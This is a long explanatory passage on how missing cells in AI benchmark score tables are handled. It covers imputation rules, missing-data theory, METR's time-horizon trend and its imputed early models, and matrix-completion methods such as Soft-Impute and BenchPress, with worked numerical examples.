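# Filling in missing benchmark results, and the circular validation of AI capability trends

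## The table of models and benchmarks, and why most of it is empty

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers run a model on the tasks and report a score, usually the percentage of correct answers. There are hundreds of models and hundreds of benchmarks, but most combinations have no published score, so it is hard to see how fast AI is improving just by lining the scores up by date. Anyone who fits a trend has to leave the missing results out, assume values for them, or estimate them from the scores that exist. If the evidence for the trend then includes those estimates, it is partly circular.

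### Scores, logits and trend lines

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, describe the usual score as an average that treats every question as equally informative. They argue that a model's capability is inferred from that average, not measured directly. Even a published score carries some error. When they tested seven small open models on original and reworded versions of the same questions, the estimated accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points.

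A score matrix has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and each cell either holds a score or is empty. A score is observed if somebody obtained it by running the test, and imputed if somebody filled it in by assumption or calculation. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses a finer-grained table, the response matrix, which has a column for every question, and treats unattempted questions as missing. A model that attempts 80 questions on a 100-question test and gets 60 right scores 75% if the other 20 count as missing and 60% if they count as wrong.

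To get a capability trend, an analyst regresses scores on release date or on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. Compute varies so much between models, from about 10²³ operations to more than 10²⁶ in recent data, that analysts take its logarithm. They usually transform the scores too, because a percentage cannot go above 100 and a straight line can. The common choice is the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the score as a fraction:

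| Score | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 |

Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, and on the logit scale it is nearly twice as large a step as going from 50% to 60%. Suppose the best model scores 50% one year and 80% the next. A straight line through the raw scores gives 110% for the third year, while one through the logits gives a logit of 2.77, which converts back to 94%.

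Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite logit, so analysts move them slightly inside that range. The transformation also magnifies small errors near 100%. Mistaking 98% for 99% changes the logit by 0.70, compared with 0.04 for mistaking 50% for 51%. An error in an imputed score close to 100% can therefore shift a trend line far more than its size in percentage points would suggest.

An analyst can also put date and compute into one regression. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this to explain each model's overall capability, which they estimated with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their equation is C = k·log F + b·(Y − Y₀), where C is capability, F is training compute, Y is the release date and Y₀ is the earliest date in the data. They found that capability rose by 0.37 units a year at fixed compute, with a 95% interval of 0.29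 to 0.46. They warned that better algorithms and bigger training runs arrived together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

### How empty the table is

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, assembled one of the more careful public tables for use with BenchPress, their gap-filling method. They collected scores from developers' release posts, technical reports and model cards, then from a fixed list of leaderboards. In May 2026 the table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in 4,493 of its 59,408 cells.

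| Collection | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, May 2026, unfiltered | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| Same, filtered | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, August 2026, unfiltered | 283 | 712 | 8,713 | 4.3% |
| Same, filtered | 129 | 253 | 4,905 | 15.0% |
| Ho and colleagues, models with at least four benchmarks | 179 | 38 | 1,324 | 19.5% |
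| HELM leaderboard, filtered | 83 | 207 | 9,776 | 56.9% |

Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged near-duplicates and then required at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark. Deleting a row or column can push another below its minimum, so they repeated the filtering until nothing changed. With minimums of 20 and 16, nothing was left. The filter they chose discarded more than half the models, and the 23.3% figure describes the well-tested ones that remained.

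Between May and August the number of scores nearly doubled, but the table became emptier because the number of cells more than tripled. Each new benchmark adds a cell for every model on the list, and at first only a handful of those cells are filled. The effect is extreme in Every Eval Ever, a community repository that takes results from almost any source. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) counted 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and a little over 200,000 results. Even if each result filled a different cell, about 0.4% of the table would be full. Results are also sparse in robotics, where 81% of more than 509 robot-control models have results on only one of 17 benchmarks (*vla-eval*, 2026).

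HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford, is the exception in the table above, probably because its operators run a common set of tests themselves. The other collections gather whatever other people chose to run and publish.

### Why cells stay empty

Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running an evaluation can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on compute for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, though they were trying to get top scores. At an illustrative $100 per cell, filling the May 2026 table would cost about $5.5 million. Developers run many tests, but even the 40 language benchmarks reported with the release of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model are only about an eighth of the 316 in the table.

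Some cells can no longer be filled. Once a developer withdraws a model that it offered only through its own servers, outsiders cannot run new benchmarks on it. Other old models cannot take some newer tests because they accept only text and the test uses images, or because the test's documents exceed their input limit. Where a model and a benchmark are incompatible in this way, there may be no true score for an imputed number to estimate.

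Evaluators save money by skipping tests that are much too easy or too hard for a model, which leaves gaps in the table. Ho and colleagues give the example of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test on which strong recent models would probably all score near the top, so a new run would reveal little. They also expect that GPT-2, a model from 2019, would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The filled cells therefore tend to form a diagonal band, with old models on easy tests and new models on hard ones. An early and a recent model may share no benchmark, so they can only be compared through models and tests in between.

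Some old benchmarks are still reported, however. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked which of 56 sampled benchmarks appeared in recent commercial releases. OpenAI reported one of them for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic reported two for Claude Opus 4.6, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020.

A table may also lack a score that exists elsewhere. Batzner and colleagues found results in 31 formats, scattered across papers, blog posts and log files. These results are hard to combine because different testing software can give different scores. They give the example of LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8.

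Selective reporting, where a developer runs a test, dislikes the result and leaves it out, is much harder to confirm, because from outside a withheld score looks the same as a test that nobody ran. Many papers assert that it happens, including *GardenBench* (2026), which describes evaluation as largely a closed-door practice. Two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, although several comparable models do. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that the public record is not enough to determine whether the scores were withheld or the tests were never run.

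The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. At the time, a few developers could test several variants and retract scores they did not want. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, the table's filled cells have a problem too, because a single row mixes scores from several models.

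Ho and colleagues tested whether developers report benchmarks selectively or tune models to particular tests. They split recent benchmarks into 9 that at least one leading developer had reported and 10 that none had, then estimated every model's capability from each group. The reported group gave estimates 0.12 units higher, about a fifth of a year's progress at the rate they measure for leading models. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large (p-values ran from 0.1 to 0.37), so the gap is not significant evidence of either practice. This is weak reassurance, because 19 benchmarks give the test little statistical power, and comparing whole benchmarks could easily miss a developer who withholds one bad score for one model.

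Comparing developers' scores with independent ones would be more direct, but both are rarely available for the same model and benchmark. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), 98.2% had results from only one party, and 180 had results from both the developer and an outsider. It is also unclear how much of a typical table depends on what developers choose to publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say in their main text that roughly half of their scores come from sources outside the model's own developer, but one of their captions attributes about four in five to the developer's own materials.

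### Three kinds of missing data

How an analyst can safely handle a missing score depends on why it is missing. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when analysts can validly ignore the process that made data go missing, and statisticians now distinguish three cases. Let R be the pattern of filled and empty cells, O everything the analyst can observe (scores, release dates, model sizes), and U the unseen scores.

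Scores are missing completely at random if P(R | O, U) = P(R), meaning that the chance of a gap doesn't depend on any score or model property. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) gives lost connections and exceeded rate limits as examples. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) reports what looks like a real case on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where 181 of 4,576 models lacked complete results. He found no relation between the gaps and model size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped those models. If the gaps are completely random, dropping the models reduces precision somewhat but introduces no bias.

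Scores are missing at random if P(R | O, U) = P(R | O). The name is confusing because the gaps can follow a strong pattern, as long as it depends only on what the analyst can see. Suppose an evaluator runs an expensive coding benchmark more often on models that did well on a cheap one. A plain average of the expensive scores will be too high. But among models with the same cheap score, whether the expensive score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been, so a method that takes the cheap score into account can correct the average. Gaps that depend only on release date are also missing at random, but if nobody has run WinoGrande on any model released after a certain date, estimates for those models have to be extrapolated from older ones.

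Scores are missing not at random if the chance of a gap still depends on U after the analyst has accounted for O. A developer who runs GPQA Diamond and publishes only a good result creates this kind of gap. Suppose five models would score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80%, and the developers of the weakest two don't publish their scores. The published average is 70%, but the true average is 60%. If developers withhold weak scores at a steady rate, the trend line may be too high but have roughly the right slope. If they become more selective over time, the line will also be too steep.

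An analyst can't tell from the table alone whether scores are missing at random or missing not at random, because the difference depends on the missing scores. They have to assume one or the other, or run some of the missing benchmarks.

### Fitting known scores and predicting unseen ones

An in-sample check compares the output of a gap-filling method or trend line with the same scores used to fit it, which makes the check easy to pass. A curve with five adjustable numbers can go exactly through five yearly scores and still give an absurd value for year six. Ho and colleagues fit 253 adjustable numbers to 1,324 scores, or about five scores per number, so some of the agreement between their model and their data comes from flexibility alone.

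An out-of-sample check uses scores that were not used to fit the method. In a held-out test, the analyst hides some known scores, predicts them and compares the predictions with the actual scores. In a backtest, the analyst fits the method to data up to a past date and predicts the scores that came afterwards. The two tests can give different results because filling in a missing score for a known model is usually easier than predicting the scores of a model that does not exist yet.

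In-sample agreement is especially misleading when the sample is small. Ho and colleagues compared capability scores with time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where their capability estimate accounted for 85% of the variation. FrontierMath scores alone accounted for 97%, but on only about ten models, so Ho and colleagues put little weight on that figure.

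A held-out test hides published scores and checks how well a method predicts them. The median absolute error of 4.6 points that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report for BenchPress therefore applies only to results that someone chose to publish. If developers withhold their weak results, the error on the truly empty cells could be larger, and hiding more of the published scores would not reveal it.

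## Filling gaps with fixed values and assumptions

The simplest ways to handle a missing score need no statistical modeling. An analyst can drop every AI model that has a gap, or average the scores each model has. They can also fill the gap with a plausible number: the benchmark's mean, zero for a model that seems too weak for the benchmark, full marks for one that seems too strong for it, or the score of a closely related model. Each of these methods can bias the trend, and in a sparse table the bias can be larger than the trend.

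### How each rule changes the slope

Suppose models A, B and C come out a year apart. A scores 40 on an easy test and never takes the hard one. B scores 80 on the easy test and 20 on the hard one. C takes only the hard test and scores 60. The average score of each model then depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | C | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete models | – | 50 | – | no trend |
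| Average the available scores | 40 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Fill with the benchmark's mean | 40 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Fill with 0 for A and 100 for C | 20 | 50 | 80 | 30 |

Dropping every model with a missing result leaves only B, and one model is not enough to fit a trend. A larger table may still have some models with complete results, but these tend to be the ones that many people wanted to test, and a trend fitted to them may not hold for the rest.

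Averaging the available scores compares A's easy-test score with C's hard-test score without adjusting for difficulty. If C had scored 30, its average would be lower than A's, even though C beat B on the hard test and B beat A on the easy one. When new models mostly take new, harder tests, averaging flattens the trend and can even reverse it.

The benchmark's mean is 60 on the easy test and 40 on the hard one. Filling the gaps with these numbers happens to give the same averages, but A now beats B by 20 points on the hard test and C loses to B by 20 on the easy one, which is the opposite of what the observed scores suggest. A mean fill gives every untested model an average score on the test it's missing. If old models lack scores on hard tests and new models lack scores on easy ones, the old models look too strong and the new ones too weak.

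Assuming 0 for A and 100 for C triples the slope. The four observed scores are unchanged, so the whole difference comes from the two assumed scores, which are the most extreme choice available. If the missing scores could be anything from 0 to 100, A's average would be between 20 and 70 and C's between 30 and 80, so the trend could be anything from a fall of 20 points a year to a rise of 30.

The observed scores narrow that range if we assume that a model that does better than another on one test does at least as well as it on the other test. A would then score at most 20 on the hard test and C at least 80 on the easy one, so the rise would be between 20 and 30 points a year. Under this assumption, averaging the available scores understates the slope by at least half, while filling the gaps with zero and full marks overstates it by at most half. Zero and full marks are therefore the better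 choice here, although they look more reckless.

The analyst's reason for filling in a score also matters. Giving A a zero because B, a stronger model, scored only 20 is an inference from test results. But if the analyst gives A a zero because it is old and old models are weak, the fill adds the assumed trend to the data. A plot of scores against release date will then show that trend.

Zero and 100 are also often the wrong floor and ceiling. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25%, and faulty questions or occasional mistakes can keep a very strong model below 100%. On the logit scale, the slope depends on which values the analyst substitutes for 0 and 100. The average logit rises by 2.5 units a year with 1% for A and 99% for C, but by 3.7 with 0.1% and 99.9%.

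A sibling model's score is often a better guess than any constant, because related models tend to have similar strengths. The direction of the error depends on which sibling the analyst uses. A smaller version of C would probably give C too low a score. A later version of A would probably give A too high a score, so some later progress would appear too early in the trend.

### METR's empty cells

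METR's time horizons are a prominent trend with filled-in results at its early end. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. The SWAA collection supplied 66 tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied 7 machine-learning research tasks that take eight hours each.

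Models attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for each model separately:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a skilled human, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because a task with t = h has a 50% chance of success. The average success rates for some of the models were:

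| Model | HCAST | RE-Bench | SWAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | – | – | 40% |
| davinci-002, standing in for GPT-3 | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, standing in for GPT-3.5 | 1% | 0% | 95% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 23% | 0% | 98% |
| o1 | 54% | 7% | 100% |
| o3 | 65% | 40% | – |
| o4-mini | 61% | 27% | – |

GPT-2 could not attempt the longer tasks because it cannot take in enough text to use the software that gives models their tools. Kwa and colleagues therefore "imputed a score of zero for GPT-2 on all tasks" in HCAST and RE-Bench. They considered this reasonable because davinci-002, a far more capable model, actually scored zero on them. They report that removing the imputed zeros had a negligible effect on their results.

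This is the most defensible kind of floor fill, since it relies on a stronger model's observed failures. Its small effect is unsurprising, because GPT-2's horizon is about 2 seconds and the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute. A curve fitted to SWAA alone would probably put GPT-2's success rate on those tasks close to zero anyway.

They give no rule for handling the missing SWAA results of o3 and o4-mini. They may have left these tasks out of the fit or counted them as successes. Counting them as successes would seem reasonable, because every model from GPT-4 onwards that took SWAA scored at least 97%, but METR's later work shows that a few failures on easy tasks can change a model's horizon substantially.

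The davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct rows are sibling fills. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, so METR tested the closest available ones, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted them at the originals' release dates. If the replacements are better than the originals, the early horizons are too high and the trend is too flat. The trend therefore relies on an assumption for each of the three models from before 2023.

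### How much the early models matter

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. To check the early part of the trend, Kwa and colleagues refitted the line using only models from 2023 onwards and only HCAST and RE-Bench, then extended it backwards. This gave a doubling time of 172 days, which is within that interval. They conclude that the two trends agree, though the recent one may be faster. The two growth rates differ by about 20%, up from within 11% in an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

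How much the 20% matters depends on how far one extends the line. If the two lines crossed at GPT-4's release in March 2023, the faster one would put GPT-2's horizon at a little over a third of the value on the slower one. That difference is small compared with the 3,300-fold rise from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes. Extended five years into the future, though, the faster line gives a horizon about 3.5 times as long as the slower one does.

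The refit leaves out GPT-2's zeros and both stand-ins, so it is good evidence that these values did not create the exponential growth. It is weaker evidence about the rate, because both lines use the same runs by GPT-4 and later models, so some agreement is inevitable. There are also too few recent data points to determine a slope on their own. For example, when Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024, at an earlier stage of the work, they got a doubling time of about three months.

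METR built SWAA to solve this problem. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), by a pseudonymous programmer who had contributed one task to HCAST, refitted the trend without SWAA, using only HCAST tasks that had never been public. No model from before 2023 had completed any of these tasks, so those models had no defined horizon and abstractapplic dropped them. The refitted trend reached month-long tasks in mid-2039. After METR's researchers objected, abstractapplic put the SWAA tasks and the early models back, and the date moved to mid-2030.

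Thomas Kwa explained in a reply that the filter made the error in the slope about 6.9 times as large. Using 32 tasks instead of 170 makes the error bars about 2.3 times as wide, and keeping only a third of the range of release dates triples the error again. When Kwa himself left out SWAA and RE-Bench and used the 2024–2025 trend, the 80% interval for month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. Dropping incomplete models avoids invented scores, but here it left a trend too imprecise to use for forecasting.

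When METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It filled the early end of the trend, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, by reusing their time horizons from the old tasks.

The doubling time for the whole period barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days. For models from 2023 onwards it fell from 165 to 131 days, because the new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those of newer models. The long trend hardly shows the effect of the new tasks because three old values fixed its early end.

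Carrying those values over is reasonable because the early models' horizons depend mostly on SWAA, and all of the added tasks came from HCAST. But the near-identical doubling time is poor evidence that the long trend is robust to a change of tasks, since three of its most influential points come from models that were never tested on the added tasks.

### Estimated task lengths

A second kind of gap in time horizon data is missing human times. The curve requires a human time for every task, but METR has none for some tasks, usually because nobody tried the task under timed conditions or because every timed attempt failed. For the 2025 paper, researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks, partly from informal test runs and similar tasks. The gaps are largest among the long tasks on which recent models are now being tested. In the January 2026 collection, METR had measured human times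 for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

These lengths are probably not missing at random. If no human tester completes a task, its length is estimated, so the estimated tasks are likely to be harder than measured tasks of the same nominal length. For measured times, Kwa and colleagues count only successful attempts. They expect this to make long tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed much longer often gave up.

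abstractapplic distrusted the estimates more than the measured times, for reasons that came from experience. Nobody at METR had successfully completed the contributed task under timed conditions, so its length came mainly from the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both were paid more if the number was higher. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. If easy tasks look too short and hard ones too long, the scale stretches and progress along it looks too fast.

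Leaving out every task with an estimated length nevertheless changed almost nothing, and the overall trend still reached month-long tasks before 2030. abstractapplic suggested that METR might have estimated well, or that models failed most of these tasks, in which case the tasks' exact lengths had little influence on the curves. The second explanation would no longer hold once models began to complete long tasks.

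Estimated task lengths can distort a slope, as in a comparison with SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects. The benchmark's annotators sorted its tasks into broad time ranges. Kwa and colleagues took a middle value for each range, then had contractors attempt six of the tasks. The middle value for the shortest range was 3.9 minutes, but the four tasks attempted from it took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 32.9. The other two, estimated at one to four hours, took about as long as the annotators had expected.

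The estimates were therefore about eight times too short for easy tasks and roughly right for harder ones. That lowers the horizons of weak models much more than those of strong ones. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. The doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Six tasks are too few to show that the time estimates explain the whole gap, but an error that shrinks as tasks get longer would make the trend steeper in this way.

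### What METR found when it varied the assumptions

By early 2026 the best models could complete most of METR's tasks, and estimates of their time horizons had become more sensitive to modelling choices that used to matter little. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives to the fitted curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The effects were largest for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours.

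One of the tests was in effect a ceiling fill. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this raised its success rate, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because the curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing an easy task. The fitting method penalises each failure by −ln(q), where q is the predicted chance of failure. The penalty is 0.69 at q = 50% and 6.9 at q = 0.1%, so one surprising failure counts as much as ten failures on tasks at the model's limit. Fitting a shallower curve reduces such penalties, but that curve drops below 50% later. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% sooner. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, because it equals h(1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon, and this grows with the steepness β.

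Giving strong models full marks on easy tasks can cut the headline number by a quarter, although an analyst might expect it to raise the number. METR found a large reduction only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was closest to the limit of the available tasks. Dropping SWAA changed horizons by less than 10%, so the unexplained gaps for o3 and o4-mini are unlikely to matter much if METR just left out the missing results.

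METR also compared how well the different curves predicted held-out results, hiding one family of similar tasks at a time. The version that gives every model the same steepness predicted best, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours. This is some reason to think the 12-hour figure was too high.

The estimated task lengths were very noisy. METR compared estimates with later measurements and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out among the tasks that look longest, because a disproportionate share of those tasks have overestimated lengths.

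METR tried to correct for this in two ways. It capped every task at eight hours, which reduced recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. It also added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would have been with no noise. This suggested that the horizon of Opus 4.6 should be roughly 25–40% lower, but this estimate is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

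A correction matters more for the trend if it affects only some models. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR identified seven problematic tasks, some of which a model could fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Excluding them raised the model's horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, and raised GPT-5's horizon by about the same percentage. An equal percentage change for every model would not change the doubling time.

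METR found that noise in the task lengths had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so correcting for it would lower only the newest points and make recent growth look slower. The choice of tasks could matter even more. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, mostly because it did very well on RE-Bench, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%.

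METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Most of the alternatives it tried gave estimates within the existing confidence intervals, partly because those intervals are wide. Since May 2026, METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks.

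## Filling gaps from the correlations between benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a model's known scores are evidence about its missing ones. The correlation can be strong even between very different tasks. For example, Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that scores on SWE-bench Verified correlate strongly with scores on the mathematics tests AIME and MATH-500. Matrix completion methods estimate these relations from the filled cells of a score matrix and use them to predict the empty ones.

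Predictions seem to depend more on benchmarks that correlate strongly with the missing one than on benchmarks that share its subject. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid every benchmark that had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the one they were predicting, the predictions became significantly worse. When they instead hid every other benchmark in the same category, such as all the other mathematics tests, they detected no change.

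### What "low rank" means

Here is a table of scores that one number per model and one number per test reproduce exactly:

| Model | Model's number | Test 1 (10) | Test 2 (20) | Test 3 (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

Every score is the model's number times the test's number. A table like this has rank 1, and the two sets of numbers together make up one factor. If C's score on test 3 were missing, we could work it out from the other scores. C scores 1.5 times as much as B on the other two tests, so it should score 1.5 × 60 = 90 on test 3. We could also fill in a new model's whole row from a single score. A model that scored 25 on test 1 would have the number 2.5, which gives 50 on test 2 and 75 on test 3.

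Now suppose a model scores 30 on both test 1 and test 2. No single number gives both scores, so the table needs a second factor. Each model and each test gets a second number, and each score becomes the sum of two products. The rank of a table is the smallest number of factors that reproduces it exactly. Real scores contain noise, so a real table is only approximately low-rank, meaning a few factors nearly reproduce it.

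The rank has to be small for the method to work on sparse data. For the 84 models and 133 benchmarks in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's filtered table, two factors require 2 × (84 + 133) = 434 numbers, or one for every six observed scores. Ten factors would require 2,170 numbers, nearly as many as there are scores. They could fit the observed scores closely while giving meaningless predictions for the missing ones.

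### Iterative PCA and Soft-Impute

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the factors that account for the most variation in a table once each column's mean has gone. It needs a complete table. Iterative PCA imputation gets around this by starting with rough guesses and improving them:

1. Fill each empty cell with the mean of its column.
2. Subtract the column means and find the best one, two or more factors for the full table.
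3. Replace each filled-in value with the value that the factors and column means give, leaving the observed scores alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the filled-in values stop changing.

Suppose C's 90 is missing from the table above. The starting guess is 45, the mean of 30 and 60. Fitting one factor raises it to 53.6 on the first pass, 59.6 on the second and 64.0 on the third. The estimate takes several dozen passes to approach 90, because each pass fits the factor partly to the previous guess. An analyst who stops early leaves the estimate too close to the column mean.

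Soft-Impute (Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) uses the same loop but also shrinks the factors. It relies on the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a table into factors and gives each one a singular value that measures its size. Iterative PCA keeps the largest few factors at full size and drops the rest. Soft-Impute subtracts a constant λ from every singular value and drops any factor whose value would fall to zero or below. If the singular values are 20, 6 and 1 and λ is 2, Soft-Impute keeps two factors with values of 18 and 4, whereas iterative PCA with two factors keeps 20 and 6.

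Repeating this step finds the completed table Z that minimises

½ Σ (x − z)² + λ‖Z‖\*

where the sum runs over the observed cells, x is the observed score, z is the corresponding value in Z, and ‖Z‖\* is the sum of the singular values of Z. The analyst chooses λ instead of a fixed number of factors. The loop also can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, which can happen with iterative PCA.

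Shrinking the factors makes the method less likely to fit noise, but it also pulls the estimates towards zero. If the columns are centred, zero is the benchmark's mean, so a large λ produces a milder form of the bias that comes from filling every gap with that mean.

### Alternating least squares with offsets

Some models are better than others overall, and some tests are easier than others. The method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose for BenchPress accounts for these differences with simple averages and uses factors only for what is left. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

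x̂ = μ + (μₘ − μ) + (μ_b − μ) + uₘ·v_b

where μ is the average of all observed scores, μₘ is the model's average and μ_b is the benchmark's average. The two differences in brackets are the model offset and the benchmark offset. In the last term, uₘ and v_b are short lists of numbers, one per factor, and the dot means multiplying them pairwise and adding up the products. The method chooses these numbers to minimise

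Σ [x − μ − (μₘ − μ) − (μ_b − μ) − uₘ·v_b]² + λ(Σ‖uₘ‖² + Σ‖v_b‖²)

The first sum covers only the observed cells, so the method needs no starting guesses for the empty ones. The second part penalises large factors, which keeps the correction small for models and benchmarks with few scores.

Solving for the u's and v's together is hard because they multiply each other. But if the v's are fixed, finding each model's u is an ordinary regression with an exact solution. With one factor, the solution is u = Σve/(Σv² + λ), where e is what remains of a score after subtracting the offsets. The algorithm solves for all the u's, then holds them fixed to solve for the v's, and keeps alternating, which gives the method its name. The result can depend on the random starting values, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos average the completed tables from ten starts.

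The offsets are easy to compute by hand. In this example, the scores are logits, with percentages in brackets, and A is the oldest model:

| Model | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (50%) | −1 (27%) | – | −0.5 |
| B | 1 (73%) | 0 (50%) | −1 (27%) | 0 |
| C | – | 1 (73%) | 0 (50%) | 0.5 |
| Test's average | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

For A on the hard test, the offsets give 0 + (−0.5 − 0) + (−0.5 − 0) = −1, or 27%. But each model in the table is one logit better than the one before it, and each test is one logit harder. If that pattern continues, A should get −2, or 12%. For C on the easy test, the offsets give too low a score, 73% compared with the pattern's 88%.

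Both errors come from the arrangement of the gaps. A's average is too high because A has no score on the hard test, and the hard test's average is too high because the weakest model has no score on it. The factors don't fix this, because with two factors and a small penalty, the best correction for both empty cells is exactly zero. Any other value would make the factors larger without improving the fit to the observed scores. Fitting all the offsets together by least squares, instead of taking plain averages, would recover 12% and 88%.

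Public score tables have gaps in roughly this arrangement, so plain averages can make the filled-in trend too flat.

### How BenchPress fills a table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who work at Microsoft Research, designed BenchPress to fill every empty cell in four steps.

BenchPress first converts percentage scores to logits, leaving the few benchmarks that use other scales, such as the Codeforces programming rating, as they are. It then standardises each benchmark by subtracting the mean of its observed scores and dividing by their standard deviation, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate the fit. Next it fits the offsets and two factors with λ = 0.1. Finally it reverses the standardisation and the logit transformation to return the scores to their original scales.

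Suppose a benchmark's logits have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and BenchPress predicts that a model will be one standard deviation above the mean. The predicted logit is 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6, which converts back to a score of 83%.

Standardising sets every benchmark's average and the overall average to zero, which leaves only the model offset. Before adding the factors, BenchPress predicts that a model will be as far above or below average on an untested benchmark as it was on the tests it took. But each benchmark's average covers only the models that took it. If an old model was typical among its contemporaries, BenchPress would initially predict an average score for it on a new benchmark that only much stronger models have taken. The factors may correct some of this if enough models have taken both old and new tests.

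Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested every combination of seven transformations and twelve prediction methods on hidden scores. They chose logits with alternating least squares because it was close to the most accurate and gave a prediction for every cell. The probit, another S-shaped transformation, did about as well as the logit. The best combinations were nearly tied, so the accuracy of the chosen one is not strong evidence for its particular model of the data.

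### The evidence for two factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two main reasons for using two factors. The first comes from a test in which they hid some of the known scores and predicted them with different numbers of factors. The median percentage error was lowest with two factors and rose with more, for both raw scores and logits.

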